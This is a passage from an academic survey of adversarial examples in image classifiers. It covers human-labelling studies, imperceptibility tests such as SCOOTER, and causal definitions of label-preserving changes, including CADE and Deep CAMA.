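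Tramèr and colleagues explain the rest with a small invented task. Each input is a list of numbers, and its correct label is +1 or −1. The first number, a, is half the label, so its sign is always right. The second, b, is +1 or −1, and in the world it matches the label barely more than half the time. But people who assemble a dataset leave out odd cases, and b matches the label in perhaps 99% of the inputs that remain. A model that looks only at b is then right on 99% of the dataset. Its answer also stays the same when every number changes by up to 0.99, because reversing the sign of b takes a change of more than 1. But a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of a, and with it the correct label, while the model's answer stays the same.

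The paper's example of such a feature in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This number is a fairly good sign of an 8 in that dataset and hardly changes under noise of 0.4, although it is presumably of little use for recognizing 8s in general. If designers know that a feature should not matter, they can vary it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting digits before adding noise. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large L∞ noise still did worse than an undefended model.

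### A certificate for the original label

Some defenses come with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested one proven to keep the correct MNIST label on at least 87% of test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that budget, the model's answer matched the original label for 96% and people's label for 63%. On the hand-altered digits, it matched people's label for only 12%, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits.

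These scores are almost exactly what a model would get if it never changed its answer. People changed their answers on 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so such a model would match them on 63% and 12%. The proof correctly guarantees that the model keeps the original image's label, but a budget of 0.4 allows changes large enough to make that label wrong.

The researchers used MNIST because in 2020 it was the only image dataset for which anyone had trained models that withstood sizeable budgets. They expected the same problem with photographs once defenses improved, citing a 2018 finding by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter that L∞ changes of 25/255 could reliably mislead people labelling the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Some defenses already aimed to withstand changes of 32/255. But the most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires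 solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). That is about a third of the change that misled people, so the digit results should not be read as evidence that today's standard tests on photographs contain many images whose correct label has changed.

### Whether people notice the alteration

Many attacks on photographs have no distance budget and instead make changes that are supposed to look natural. *SCOOTER* tested that claim on participants recruited online. To enter the main study, they had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each participant then rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images checked attention, for example by displaying a written instruction to choose a particular answer. A separate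 group of 50 to 74 people rated the images for each attack.

Three of the six attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the entire picture, cAdv recolours selected regions, and NCF gives each segment colours that are realistic for that kind of object. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. AdvPP is the probabilistic method of Zhang and colleagues.

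To call an attack imperceptible, researchers have to show that people rate altered and real photographs about equally. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it only measures the evidence against the assumption that the two average ratings are equal. When that evidence is weak, the averages may be equal, or the study may have had too few raters to detect a difference. If a nonsignificant result were enough, a study with only five raters could make almost any attack look imperceptible.

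An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the averages differ by more than a stated margin, here 0.2 points. To reject it, one test must rule out that real photographs score more than 0.2 higher, and another that they score more than 0.2 lower. To choose the margin, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 raters from each of the first three experiments. The average score for real photographs moved by up to 0.19 in either direction depending on who was in the group. The margin therefore reflects how much raters vary, not how large a difference would matter to someone an attacker wants to deceive.

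The exact margin made no difference to the outcome, because all six attacks failed by a wide distance.

| Attack | Images that fooled the model | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap | Combined score on automated metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 17 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 11 |
| SemAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 21 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 21 |
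| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 19 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 31 |

Even for AdvPP, the gap is more than five times the margin. A follow-up with 50 more people tested a seventh attack, designed to fool models it had no access to. Its gap was slightly smaller, at 1.01, but it also failed the equivalence test, and only 3.6% of its images fooled the model.

The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is a better guide than the rating of the altered images alone, because subtle attacks also made people doubt real photographs. Real photographs scored between 0.9 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP and 0.72 alongside ACA. Participants in those two experiments also took longer, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 18 or 19.

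### How demanding the test was

The test was hard for the attacks because they had to fool a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ noise, using photographs that were among those it classified correctly with the most confidence. Fooling this network probably takes larger changes than fooling an ordinary one, which the researchers suggest is one reason NCF and cAdv looked worse than in the papers that introduced them.

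The participants were also alert to edits. The recruitment notice included the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?" The instructions showed examples of odd colours and unusually sharp edges, and a leaderboard rewarded correct ratings. Gilmer and colleagues' boxing fans have no such reason to look closely, and wouldn't mind if they noticed an edit. The results are good evidence about viewers who are checking for edits, but an attack that failed here might still get past someone who isn't.

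In the table, the attacks that fool models more often are not always more visible. NCF succeeds more often than AdvPP and its changes are more visible, but SemAdv and ACA have similar gaps and very different success rates. The comparison is also limited because participants rated only the altered images that had fooled the model. There were about 240 of these for AdvPP, out of 2,966 photographs, and more than 2,700 for NCF. AdvPP may look better partly because the few photographs it succeeded on needed little change.

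### The label question that the raters did not answer

*SCOOTER* defines a valid attack as one that leaves the annotators' most common label unchanged, but the study did not test this condition, because participants rated how modified each picture looked and did not say what it showed.

The omission matters most for ACA. The researchers describe its outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. They also tested the altered images on four networks that the attacks had not targeted. On ACA's images, accuracy fell from 99% to 27% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and to between 30% and 36% for the other three. The researchers take this as a sign that the attack transfers well between models. But some of the images may no longer show the original object, and for those a network should give a different answer. Asking the same participants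 to name the object would have distinguished between these two explanations.

### Automated substitutes for human raters

A study that shows altered images to people costs about $293 per attack, so researchers often use automated quality measures instead. NCF ranked first on a combination of eight such measures, even though people found its images the easiest to spot. AdvPP ranked second to last.

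The number of images may explain part of this reversal. One of the measures, the Fréchet distance, compares the whole set of altered pictures with a set of real ones, and lower is better. NCF scored 147 and AdvPP 1,865. About 240 pictures can't cover the variety of nearly 3,000 photographs as well as 2,700 can, even if each one looks good. The attacks with the fewest images have the highest distances.

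Comparing image by image avoids this problem, but the measures still did poorly. The researchers computed 15 measures that compare each altered picture with its original, then correlated each measure's ranking of the images with the human raters' ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The most consistent measure, TOPIQ, reached 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but only 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv.

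They also gave the rating instructions to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, at a cost of at most about $5 per attack. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real. It detected roughly nine in ten of the altered images for four of the attacks, but only 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP, whose images it gave an average rating of +0.50. It is therefore a cheap way to reject obvious failures, but it would have passed most images from AdvPP, the attack where human judgment was most needed.

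### Changing what people see in a fifteenth of a second

The digit attacks change a person's answer by changing the digit, but Elsayed and colleagues tried to mislead hurried viewers without changing what the picture shows. They optimised each alteration against ten networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. They also added a layer to the front of each network to blur the image the way the eye does away from the centre of gaze, so the attack could not rely on details that people don't see.

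The 38 participants looked at a cross in the middle of a screen, saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds and then saw a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. They pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", to classify the picture. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so even a small effect of the alteration can be measured. The short exposure also limits the brain's use of feedback between its visual areas, a kind of feedback that the networks in the study don't have.

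Participants saw pictures under four conditions:

- The original photograph.
- The photograph with an alteration that pushes networks towards the other answer, changing pixels by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.
- The same photograph with that alteration turned upside down.
- A picture of something else, such as an airplane, with an alteration that pushes networks towards one of the two answers.

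The upside-down alteration controls for image quality. It adds as much clutter to the picture as the upright one, so if people err more often with the upright version, clutter alone can't be the reason. With the airplane, neither button is correct, so an alteration can't lower anyone's accuracy. If people consistently prefer the answer it targets, that means it has influenced which answer they choose.

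Elsayed and colleagues report that alterations which transfer well between networks influenced the choices of people who barely had time to look. This does not show that the same alterations mislead people who can study the picture. It does affect how to collect labels, because annotators who hurry may make some of the same errors that the attack causes in models. A study that treats their answers as correct would then undercount the models' mistakes.

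### Measuring the gap between people and networks in dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues compare the range of images that a network classifies as cats with the range that people recognize as cats. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all images that it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start with random static and adjust the pixels step by step until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 90%.

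They then estimate how many dimensions the sample has, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. One of their two measures is the participation ratio, which uses the variances λ of the sample along its main directions:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6² / 18 = 2, because one direction accounts for most of the variation. If all three variances are equal, the ratio is 3.

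A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. For a standard network with 95% accuracy on ordinary images, the participation ratio was about 3,060 for each class, compared with about 10 for the dataset's own photographs of a class. An ImageNet image has 150,528 numbers, and the ratio exceeded 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for photographs. Because volume generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, the paper calls this gap an exponential misalignment between machines and people.

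One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that the images a network calls "cat" vary in nearly every direction. A photograph of a dog can then differ greatly from all of them in only a few directions, so a small change may be enough to make the network call it "cat". In a simplified model that replaces the real set of images with an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets withstood attacks better, as the explanation predicts. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had a far higher dimension than sets of real photographs. Only the few classes whose dimension came close to that of photographs showed signs of matching human perception.

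There is good evidence that networks confidently label static as a cat, but the size of the gap between networks and people is less certain. Photographs from a dataset stand in for human perception, and people recognise cats in many pictures that no such dataset contains. For example, people still recognise a cat under faint static, which varies in all 3,072 directions. The two samples also come from different starting points. Fooling a weak network takes only a slight adjustment to the static, so its sample probably keeps most of the dimensions of static. A robust network requires a larger adjustment, which could lower the dimension and by itself produce some of the correlation with robustness. The results for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, are consistent with this concern, since its figure for a string of random letters was statistically indistinguishable from its figures for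 real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". A fairer comparison would start people from the same static and ask when they first see a cat.

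## Causal definitions of a valid change

Several researchers have tried to use knowledge of how the data arise to determine which changes are valid before anyone makes them. They consider a change valid if it acts only on causes of the input that do not affect the correct label. A human judge, by contrast, can assess an altered picture only after someone has made it.

### Changing only what an attacker can reach

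Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, sort the causes of an input X into three groups. Y is the label, M contains the causes that someone can manipulate, and Z contains all the others. For a handwritten digit, Y is the number, Z includes the writer's style, and M includes shifting or rotating the image. A valid perturbation is an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z as they were. If g is the process that turns causes into images, then

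original: x = g(y, z, m)

altered: x′ = g(y, z, m′).

Both images have the correct label y, because the definition holds y fixed.

The definition excludes interventions on Y, or on anything that causes Y, because they change the true answer. It excludes interventions on Z because the attacker can't change Z, as with a person's genes. A forger who copies someone else's handwriting changes the style but not the number, so the label stays the same. The definition excludes this change only because it puts style in Z.

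The definition does not require a change to be imperceptible or to stay within a perturbation budget. Zhang, Zhang and Li point out that people recognise objects despite drastic changes in lighting, and want models to do the same. Moving a digit three pixels sideways exceeds the usual distance limits but is a valid change under this definition.

In ordinary data, M may depend on Y. Suppose people stand further back to photograph large dogs, so that distance from the camera is a clue to the breed. An attacker who chooses the distance breaks that link but doesn't change g, the process that combines label, style and manipulation into an image. A model that has learned g can therefore still infer the label with Bayes' rule, p(y | x) ∝ p(y) × p(x | y), by estimating how likely each label is to produce the image. An ordinary classifier learns only to map pixels to labels, and may have learned to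 rely on clues such as camera distance.

The definition fits ordinary noise attacks poorly. Zhang, Zhang and Li first describe these attacks as a special kind of intervention on M, chosen to deceive a model, but later say that two standard ones, FGSM and PGD, may not be valid. Both use the model's gradient to find the pixel changes that increase its error fastest. The resulting noise depends on Y, so it might change the correct label.

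It might, but dependence on Y is a poor test of whether it does. Adding the same stroke to every digit in a dataset doesn't depend on the labels, yet it turns some 3s into 8s. Choosing the most damaging shift for each digit depends on both the label and the model, but every digit stays legible if the shifts are small. The larger problem is that the paper includes noise in M. If the noise can take any value at any pixel, some setting of M turns any digit into any other, so the requirement to intervene only on M excludes nothing. The definition is useful only when M consists of specific operations, such as moving the camera or dimming a lamp.

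### Parents, children and co-parents

In a table of measurements, unlike an image, each cause may have its own column. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, ask which columns an attacker should change. They start from the fact that an ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. Changing the label or its parents would change the right answer, so they rule that out. Three propositions cover the rest:

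1. Only the label's parents, children and co-parents help to predict it. Together they form its Markov blanket, and once a model has their values, the other variables add nothing.
2. An intervention on a child of the label changes p(y | x). An intervention on a co-parent that is not also a child leaves p(y | x) unchanged.
3. For an image, the causes are hidden. If interventions on them change p(y | x), they must also have changed the joint probability distribution of those causes.

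The second proposition follows from how p(y | x) factorizes. It is proportional to the probability of y given its parents, multiplied by the probability of each child given that child's parents. Setting a child from outside replaces its factor with one that doesn't contain y, so the child no longer carries evidence about the label. The equation that produces a co-parent contributes no factor that depends on y, so replacing it doesn't change p(y | x).

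Cai and colleagues illustrate this with four linear equations, in which x₁ is a parent of y, x₂ is a child and x₃ is a co-parent:

```
x₁ := u₁
y  := a·x₁ + u_y
x₃ := u₃
x₂ := b·x₃ + c·y + u₂
```

The noise terms are independent and have a mean of zero. With unlimited data, the linear model that best predicts y from the other three variables has the weights

w₁ = σ₂²a / D, w₂ = σ_y²c / D, w₃ = −σ_y²bc / D, where D = σ₂² + σ_y²c².

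Here σ₂² and σ_y² are the variances of u₂ and u_y. If every coefficient and variance is 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The parent x₁ estimates y with error u_y, and the difference x₂ − x₃ estimates y with error u₂. Because the two errors have equal variance, the best prediction is the average of the two estimates.

Take a case in which both noise terms happen to be zero, so the prediction starts out exactly right.

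| Change | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | True y | Prediction | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| Child raised by 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Co-parent raised by 2, child responds | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Co-parent raised by 2, child held still | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Raising the child makes the second estimate wrong, and the model's prediction moves halfway towards it. Raising the co-parent raises the child by the same amount, so x₂ − x₃ stays at 2 and the prediction doesn't change. In the last row, the difference falls to 0 although y is still 2. This is really an intervention on two variables, because something must keep the child from changing with the co-parent.

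Cai and colleagues consider changes like the last one unrealistic. They give the example of a loan applicant whose income rises while their debt-to-income ratio stays the same. They therefore recompute the effects of every change, using the abduction, action and prediction steps described earlier, and call the results counterfactual adversarial examples. This is reasonable if the attacker has to change the applicant's finances. But an attacker who can edit the stored record can make the change in the last row directly, so a security test that excludes it would miss a workable attack.

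None of the three changes would affect a model that used only x₁, which Cai and colleagues describe as the most robust choice. But this model is less accurate, with an average squared error of 1 on untouched data, compared with 0.5 for the fitted model. Such a model may not be possible for images, because if the label is a cause of the picture, the input contains only the label's effects and not its causes.

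The reassurance about co-parents also has limits. Buildings are a co-parent of the car in the earlier example, yet the false house fronts made them useless as a sign of cars. The proposition doesn't apply there because the calculation leaves out the place. Given the place, the probability of a car is the same whether the buildings are real or false. The proposition is also about exact probabilities, which a trained network only approximates. In the paper's image experiments, attacks on a co-parent often succeeded, though less often than attacks on a child.

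The third proposition is weaker than the other two. A change in the distribution of the hidden causes is necessary for p(y | x) to change, but Cai and colleagues don't prove that it is sufficient. They argue that exceptions would require extreme coincidences, but clear photographs seem to be an ordinary exception. If a picture plainly shows a car, the probability of a car given that picture is 1, however often cars appear in such surroundings. The paper illustrates its theory with a car in space, which people still recognise but a network classifies as a satellite. The true probability of a car hasn't changed, but the training pictures contained no cars in space, so training did not determine how the network would classify one. The third proposition gives an attacker little guidance for inputs with an obvious label, which matter most in research on adversarial examples.

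### Adversarial examples as tampered correlations

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) propose in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* that all adversarial attacks exploit correlations produced by a confounder, such as the one a model learns when it takes buildings as a sign of cars. In their causal graph, a hidden pattern C affects both the image X and the output Y, and X also affects Y directly. In their example, the digit 1 tends to come with many vertical edges. A model can do well by counting these edges, so an attacker can push it towards "1" by scattering faint vertical edges over another digit, without drawing a 1.

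The theory compares two probabilities. P(Y | X = x) describes which outputs go with an image x in the data, including any association due to C. P(Y | do(X = x)) describes what would follow if someone set the image to x regardless of C. The difference between them is the confounding effect. An attack aiming at the wrong answer ŷ looks for a small change δ that will

maximise P(Y = ŷ | X = x + δ) − P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ))

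while keeping P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ)) = P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x)).

The second line is the requirement of label preservation in causal terms. If a change alters the causal effect, Tang and colleagues call it "poisoning" and leave it out of the theory. (The word usually refers to tampering with training data.)

They also give a linear version, x = w₁c + b and y = w₂x + w₃c, where c is the confounder and b is the part of x that doesn't come from c. Let every weight be 1, and let c and b be independent with a variance of 1. Raising x by 2 without changing c then raises y by 2. But a line fitted to the data has a slope of 1.5, because half of the variation in x comes from c, which also raises y. It therefore predicts a rise of 3, and the extra 1 is the confounding effect.

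The paper defines Y as the model's prediction, which creates a problem for its account. A trained network computes its prediction from the pixels alone, so the prediction is the same whether a camera or an attacker produced them. P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are therefore equal, and there is no confounding effect to exploit. The theory makes more sense if Y is the correct label. A model then learns P(Y | X) from its training data when it should have learned P(Y | do(X)).

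Even in that form, the claim to cover all attacks is too strong. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem shows that tiny input changes also flip the outputs of networks with random weights, which have not learned any correlations. Tampered correlations therefore can't explain every adversarial example, though they are a plausible explanation for some, such as those that fool many different networks trained on the same data.

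### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

The word "counterfactual" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the causal one. A bank's program refuses a loan, and the applicant asks why. A counterfactual explanation might be that the program would have accepted her if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer. It describes the closest input that would have received a different decision. Finding it doesn't require a causal model, and the usual method is to choose x′ to

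minimise d(x, x′) + λ × d′(f(x′), y_des).

The first term is the distance from the original, and the second is small when the model gives the desired answer y_des. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The same search produces adversarial examples. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) asks whether the two differ. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues had described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift saw no mathematical difference either. They distinguish the two by whether the changed features mean something to people, as salary does and a single pixel does not.

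Freiesleben uses a thought experiment to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. Suppose a classifier is right about every image that has a correct label. The closest image to a given 3 that it doesn't classify as a 3 might be a 9 that looks rather like the 3. This 9 is a good explanation of where the classifier's decision boundary lies, but it isn't an adversarial example, because the image really is a 9. A perfect classifier therefore has counterfactual explanations but no adversarial examples, since only adversarial examples have to be misclassified.

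A second, lesser difference is that an explanation needs the closest input, while an attack can use any input that is close enough. Suppose a program that ignores gender refuses an applicant it would have accepted with more savings. It would also accept an application with more savings and a different gender, which is still fairly close to hers. Using that application as an explanation would wrongly suggest that gender played a part, but it would be just as effective an attack as changing her savings alone.

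The thought experiment settles the definitions but doesn't show how often the two overlap in practice. Freiesleben suggests why the search so often finds errors in images. The training photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and photographs of different classes are far apart, so the nearest image to which the model gives a different answer is probably one on which it is unreliable. Such errors are less likely in records with a few meaningful columns, and the methods that search these records often add limits to keep the result realistic.

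His formal definition calls x′ adversarial if it lies within ε of x, f(x′) ≠ f(x), and f(x′) differs from the true label of x′. When the stroke turns a 3 into an 8, a model that switches to "8" is correct, and a model that stays with "3" is wrong but hasn't changed its answer, so neither case counts. If the model switches to "5", the 8 is an adversarial example even though its correct label has changed. The definition therefore requires an error on the altered input but allows the true label to change. It has no causal terms. The true label usually comes from expert human evaluation, so this definition also depends on a human judge.

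Causes matter when someone acts on an explanation. Freiesleben notes that by the time the applicant has earned her raise, she may be five years older, and the program may refuse her because of her age. The explanation did not mention this change in her age. Cai and colleagues recompute the effects of each change, which is meant to capture such consequences.

### A 6 turned upside down

A causal definition can replace the human judge only if people give the same label before and after every valid change. This condition fails for rotation, which Zhang, Zhang and Li include in M with no limit on the angle. Turning a 6 through 180 degrees is therefore a valid change that leaves its label as 6, but people read the result as a 9. If a model answers "9", that is an error under the causal definition but not according to the human judge.

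Limiting the angle, say to the 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues allowed, would reintroduce human judgment. The graph shows only that rotation affects the image, and the number 30 comes from knowing how people read digits. One limit also won't suit every digit, since a half turn can leave a 0 or an 8 readable but turns a 6 into a 9. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same difficulty with a single pixel budget for a whole dataset.

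A better defence is that we sometimes want the causal label. If a parcel marked 6 travels upside down along a conveyor belt, it is still parcel 6, and a worker who reads 9 will send it to the wrong place. The worker can avoid the mistake if other print on the parcel shows which way up it is. But if a picture is cropped to the digit alone, an upside-down 6 may match an upright 9 pixel for pixel. A classifier has to give identical inputs the same answer, so it can't be right about both under the causal definition. A human judge's label depends only on the image, but a causal label also depends on how the image came about, so a classifier may be unable to give the correct causal label when the image doesn't show that history.

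The same thing happens with light in the photograph of the car on the road. Sunlight is a nuisance variable, so setting it to zero is a valid intervention, and under the equations the scene still contains a car. But the picture is black, so a human judge would return ⊥, the label for an input that shows none of the classes. The causal label is more useful than the judge's for a driver-assistance system, because the car is still there in the dark and answering "no car" would be dangerous. The best answer would be that the system can't tell, but neither labeling counts that answer as correct.

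A causal graph also sets no limit on how visible a change may be. This is a weaker objection, because many attackers don't need to hide anything, as in Gilmer and colleagues' example of a pirated boxing match. If an application requires subtle changes, its designers can limit M separately. A limit on degrees of rotation or lamp brightness is easier to connect to a real attacker than a limit on pixel distance, though someone still has to choose it.

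### Whether the label causes the image

All of this assumes that the label causes the image. Schölkopf and colleagues describe three ways the same set of labelled digits could arise, each with a different causal structure.

| How the digits got their labels | What causes what | Can editing a finished image change its label? |
|---|---|---|
| A writer receives a list of labels and writes the digits | The label causes the image | No |
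| A writer decides what to write and records the choice | The decision causes both | No |
| A person looks at finished images and labels them | The image causes the label | Yes |

Zhang, Zhang and Li adopt the first structure, in which an upside-down 6 is still a 6. Under the third structure, the annotator sees a 9 and labels it "9". Many image datasets got their labels this way, from people looking at pictures.

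The choice matters a lot for the confounder theory if Y is the correct label. In the first two arrangements, altering a finished picture can't change what the writer set out to write. P(Y | do(X = x′)) is then the same for every x′, so the condition meant to preserve the label permits any alteration, including one that turns a 3 into an 8. In the third arrangement, P(Y | do(X = x′)) is the distribution of labels that people give when they look at x′, which *SCOOTER* writes as P_H(y | x′). The condition then preserves the label as intended, but only because it relies on human judgment.

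The propositions about where to attack also change if the image causes the label. The image is then the label's parent, and Cai and colleagues rule out interventions on parents because they change the label. Taken literally, this would forbid even faint noise on a photograph of a bird. The rule is too strict here, since not every change in the pixels changes an annotator's answer. Finding out which changes do requires asking annotators.

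The best reply is to distinguish the object from the annotation, since both are called the label. The object causes an image, and the image causes the annotation. If Y is the object, the annotator measures Y, accurately on ordinary pictures and less accurately on dark or upside-down ones. A valid change then preserves the object, and people's answers are evidence of whether it did. This works well for cars and dogs, which exist whether or not anyone photographs them. It works less well for digits, because written numbers depend on a convention between writers and readers. If every reader takes a mark for a 9, it is hard to argue that it is a 6. An altered photograph that matches no real scene has no object behind it, so its true class is unclear, a difficulty that Elsayed and colleagues raised.

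Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize that the direction of causation may also affect how easily attacks succeed. If the image causes the label and a model has learned the mechanism that links them, the model should remain correct under every intervention that the causal model allows, and adversarial examples should be harder to find. As support, they cite analysis by synthesis, a defense that models how each label produces images. But this method did not by itself teach a network which strokes matter to a reader. In the digit studies with human observers, the ABS model, which uses it, agreed with people's new labels less often than an undefended network did.

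### Causes that pictures do not reveal

Testing a change against a causal graph requires knowing which causes produced a given image, even when the graph is right. Zhang, Zhang and Li assume that the graph is known, and Cai and colleagues call obtaining the causal process an open challenge. For images, the variables are also unknown, and Schölkopf and colleagues regard discovering them from raw data as a central problem for the field.

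A digit may slant by 10 degrees because the writer's hand slants, which belongs to Z, or because someone turned the page, which belongs to M. If only the total slant affects the pixels, no single picture can show which happened, and a large collection can show it only with further assumptions about how writers and pages vary. Confusing the two would affect judgments of what the attacker could do, but neither kind of slant changes the label. A learned variable that mixed a nuisance with the label would be a worse problem. For example, if most of the 1s in a training set slant and most of the 7s are upright, a generator's control for slant might also shorten the top bar of a 7. An attacker using this control would then change some 7s into 1s while believing that the change affected only M.

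Experiments can often show which cause of an image has changed when pictures alone can't. Someone who turns the page and photographs it again knows what they changed, just as the photographers for *ObjectDrop* knew which object they had removed. In a simulated scene, the program lists every cause.

Tang and colleagues try to avoid having to observe the confounder. They use an instrumental variable, which affects the image, is independent of the confounder and influences the output only through the image. In the linear example, adding an instrument r gives x = c + r + b. If r rises by 2 while c and b stay the same, x and y both rise by 2. The ratio of the two changes is 1, the true causal effect, whereas the line fitted to the data had a slope of 1.5. For real images, their instrument is a set of masks that imitate how the eye samples a scene most densely at the centre of gaze. They have to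 assume that the effect of causal features grows in proportion to how much of the image a mask covers, and that the effect of confounders doesn't. The second assumption may fail for a confounder that covers the whole picture, such as a colour cast.

Partial knowledge of the causal graph may be enough. To accept a three-pixel shift, for example, we only need to know that a digit's position doesn't affect which digit it is. Zhang, Zhang and Li also found, in simulated data, that their method still beat an ordinary network when the graph contained a few mistakes. Some mistakes do more harm than others when the graph is used to decide which changes are valid. A tester who mistakes a nuisance for a cause of the label will leave out some legitimate attacks, while one who mistakes a cause for a nuisance will penalise models for correct answers. Showing people a sample of the altered inputs would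 expose this last mistake, provided they can interpret that kind of data.

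## Experiments with causal models of images

Researchers who generate data from their own equations know exactly which changes don't affect the label. For photographs of faces or chest X-rays, they have to assume a causal graph and train a network to simulate its effects. An apparent error may come from the model under test, the assumed graph or the simulation. Experiments with a known graph help researchers distinguish these sources.

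### Records with known equations

Cai and colleagues tested their attack, CADE, on made-up records of eight numbers, one of which, y, is the number to predict. Two of the others add nothing once the rest are known. The remaining equations are

```
y  := p₁ + p₂ + u_y      p₁ and p₂ are the parents of y
k  := u_k                co-parent
c₁ := k + 4y + u₁        first child
c₂ := c₁ + y + u₂        second child
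```

where every noise term has a variance of 1. They trained linear models and small neural networks to predict y, then changed selected variables by up to half their range. Changing the co-parent and letting the children respond did no damage, as their theory predicts. Changing a child did a lot, and one child was nearly as effective as two.

An attack on the first child also did more damage when they recomputed its effects than when they left the other numbers alone. The equations explain why. With unlimited data, the best linear prediction is

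ŷ = [p₁ + p₂ + 4(c₁ − k) + (c₂ − c₁)] / 18.

Raising c₁ by 1 also raises c₂ by 1, so the last bracket stays the same and the prediction rises by 4/18, or 0.22. If c₂ is held fixed, the last bracket falls by 1 and the prediction rises by only 0.17. The reverse is true for the co-parent, as the earlier example with four equations showed. Recomputing the effects of a change therefore makes some attacks stronger and others harmless.

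### A pendulum and its shadow

The same researchers also tested CADE on computer-drawn pictures of a pendulum, a lamp and the pendulum's shadow. The label is the pendulum's angle. The label's children are the shadow's length and position, and the lamp's angle is a co-parent. Classifiers had to assign each picture to one of 50 angle classes. The angles run from 0 to 45 degrees, so each class spans 0.9 degrees if the classes are equally wide.

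A simulator draws these pictures, but for their main test Cai and colleagues altered them with a trained generator, the kind of tool that real photographs would require. The attack has four steps:

1. Encode. A network turns the picture into four numbers, meant to be the pendulum's angle, the lamp's angle, and the shadow's length and position.
2. Intervene. The program works out each variable's noise term, then changes the chosen variables by up to 30% of their range.
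3. Propagate. It recomputes whatever depends on them. If the lamp has moved, the shadow moves too, but the pendulum stays where it was.
4. Decode. A second network draws the new picture.

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's gradient to choose each change. The attacks here run for 20 rounds. The table gives the attack success rate against a standard ResNet-50, then the rate when the same images are given to a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel noise. The last column gives the success rate of random changes against the standard network.

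| Variables changed | White-box | Same pictures, adversarially trained network | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp angle (co-parent) | 75.3% | 72.8% | 57.7% |
| Shadow length (child) | 98.6% | 96.3% | 84.2% |
| Shadow position (child) | 95.0% | 93.9% | 72.2% |
| All three | 99.4% | 98.6% | 87.6% |

PGD, the standard pixel attack, fooled the standard network every time, but its images fooled the adversarially trained network only 0.3% of the time. The comparison favors CADE because the adversarially trained network had trained on exactly this kind and size of noise. It still shows that training against noise gives little protection against a changed shadow.

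The 75.3% for the lamp is puzzling because moving the lamp, with the shadow following correctly, produces an ordinary picture, which the model should classify correctly according to the theory. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may find weak spots in the classifier, and that a classifier trained on perfect drawings may fail on the generator's imperfect ones.

Random changes to the lamp, which use no gradient, succeeded 57.7% of the time. When the simulator drew the randomly changed pictures instead of the generator, the success rate fell almost to zero. The generator is therefore probably responsible for most of the 57.7%, and the gradient for any success above that rate. A cleaner control would be to encode and decode each picture without changing anything and count the errors.

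Another possibility, which the paper does not raise, is that the generator redraws the pendulum one degree away from its old position. This would change the correct class, so a model that gave the new class would be right, but its answer would still count as an error in the success rate. Few people could see a one-degree difference, so checking for this would require measuring the angle in the redrawn pictures.

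The simulator results avoid this problem because the pendulum's angle stays exactly the same. Changes to the shadow still fooled the classifier, though less often than with the generator. These are real errors because the pendulum is clearly visible, yet the classifier relies partly on the shadow to determine its angle.

### Shifted digits

Zhang, Zhang and Li built Deep CAMA as a defense against adversarial examples. In its main test, part of the causal graph is known because the researchers shifted the digits themselves. The model must learn the rest, such as writing style, from the images.

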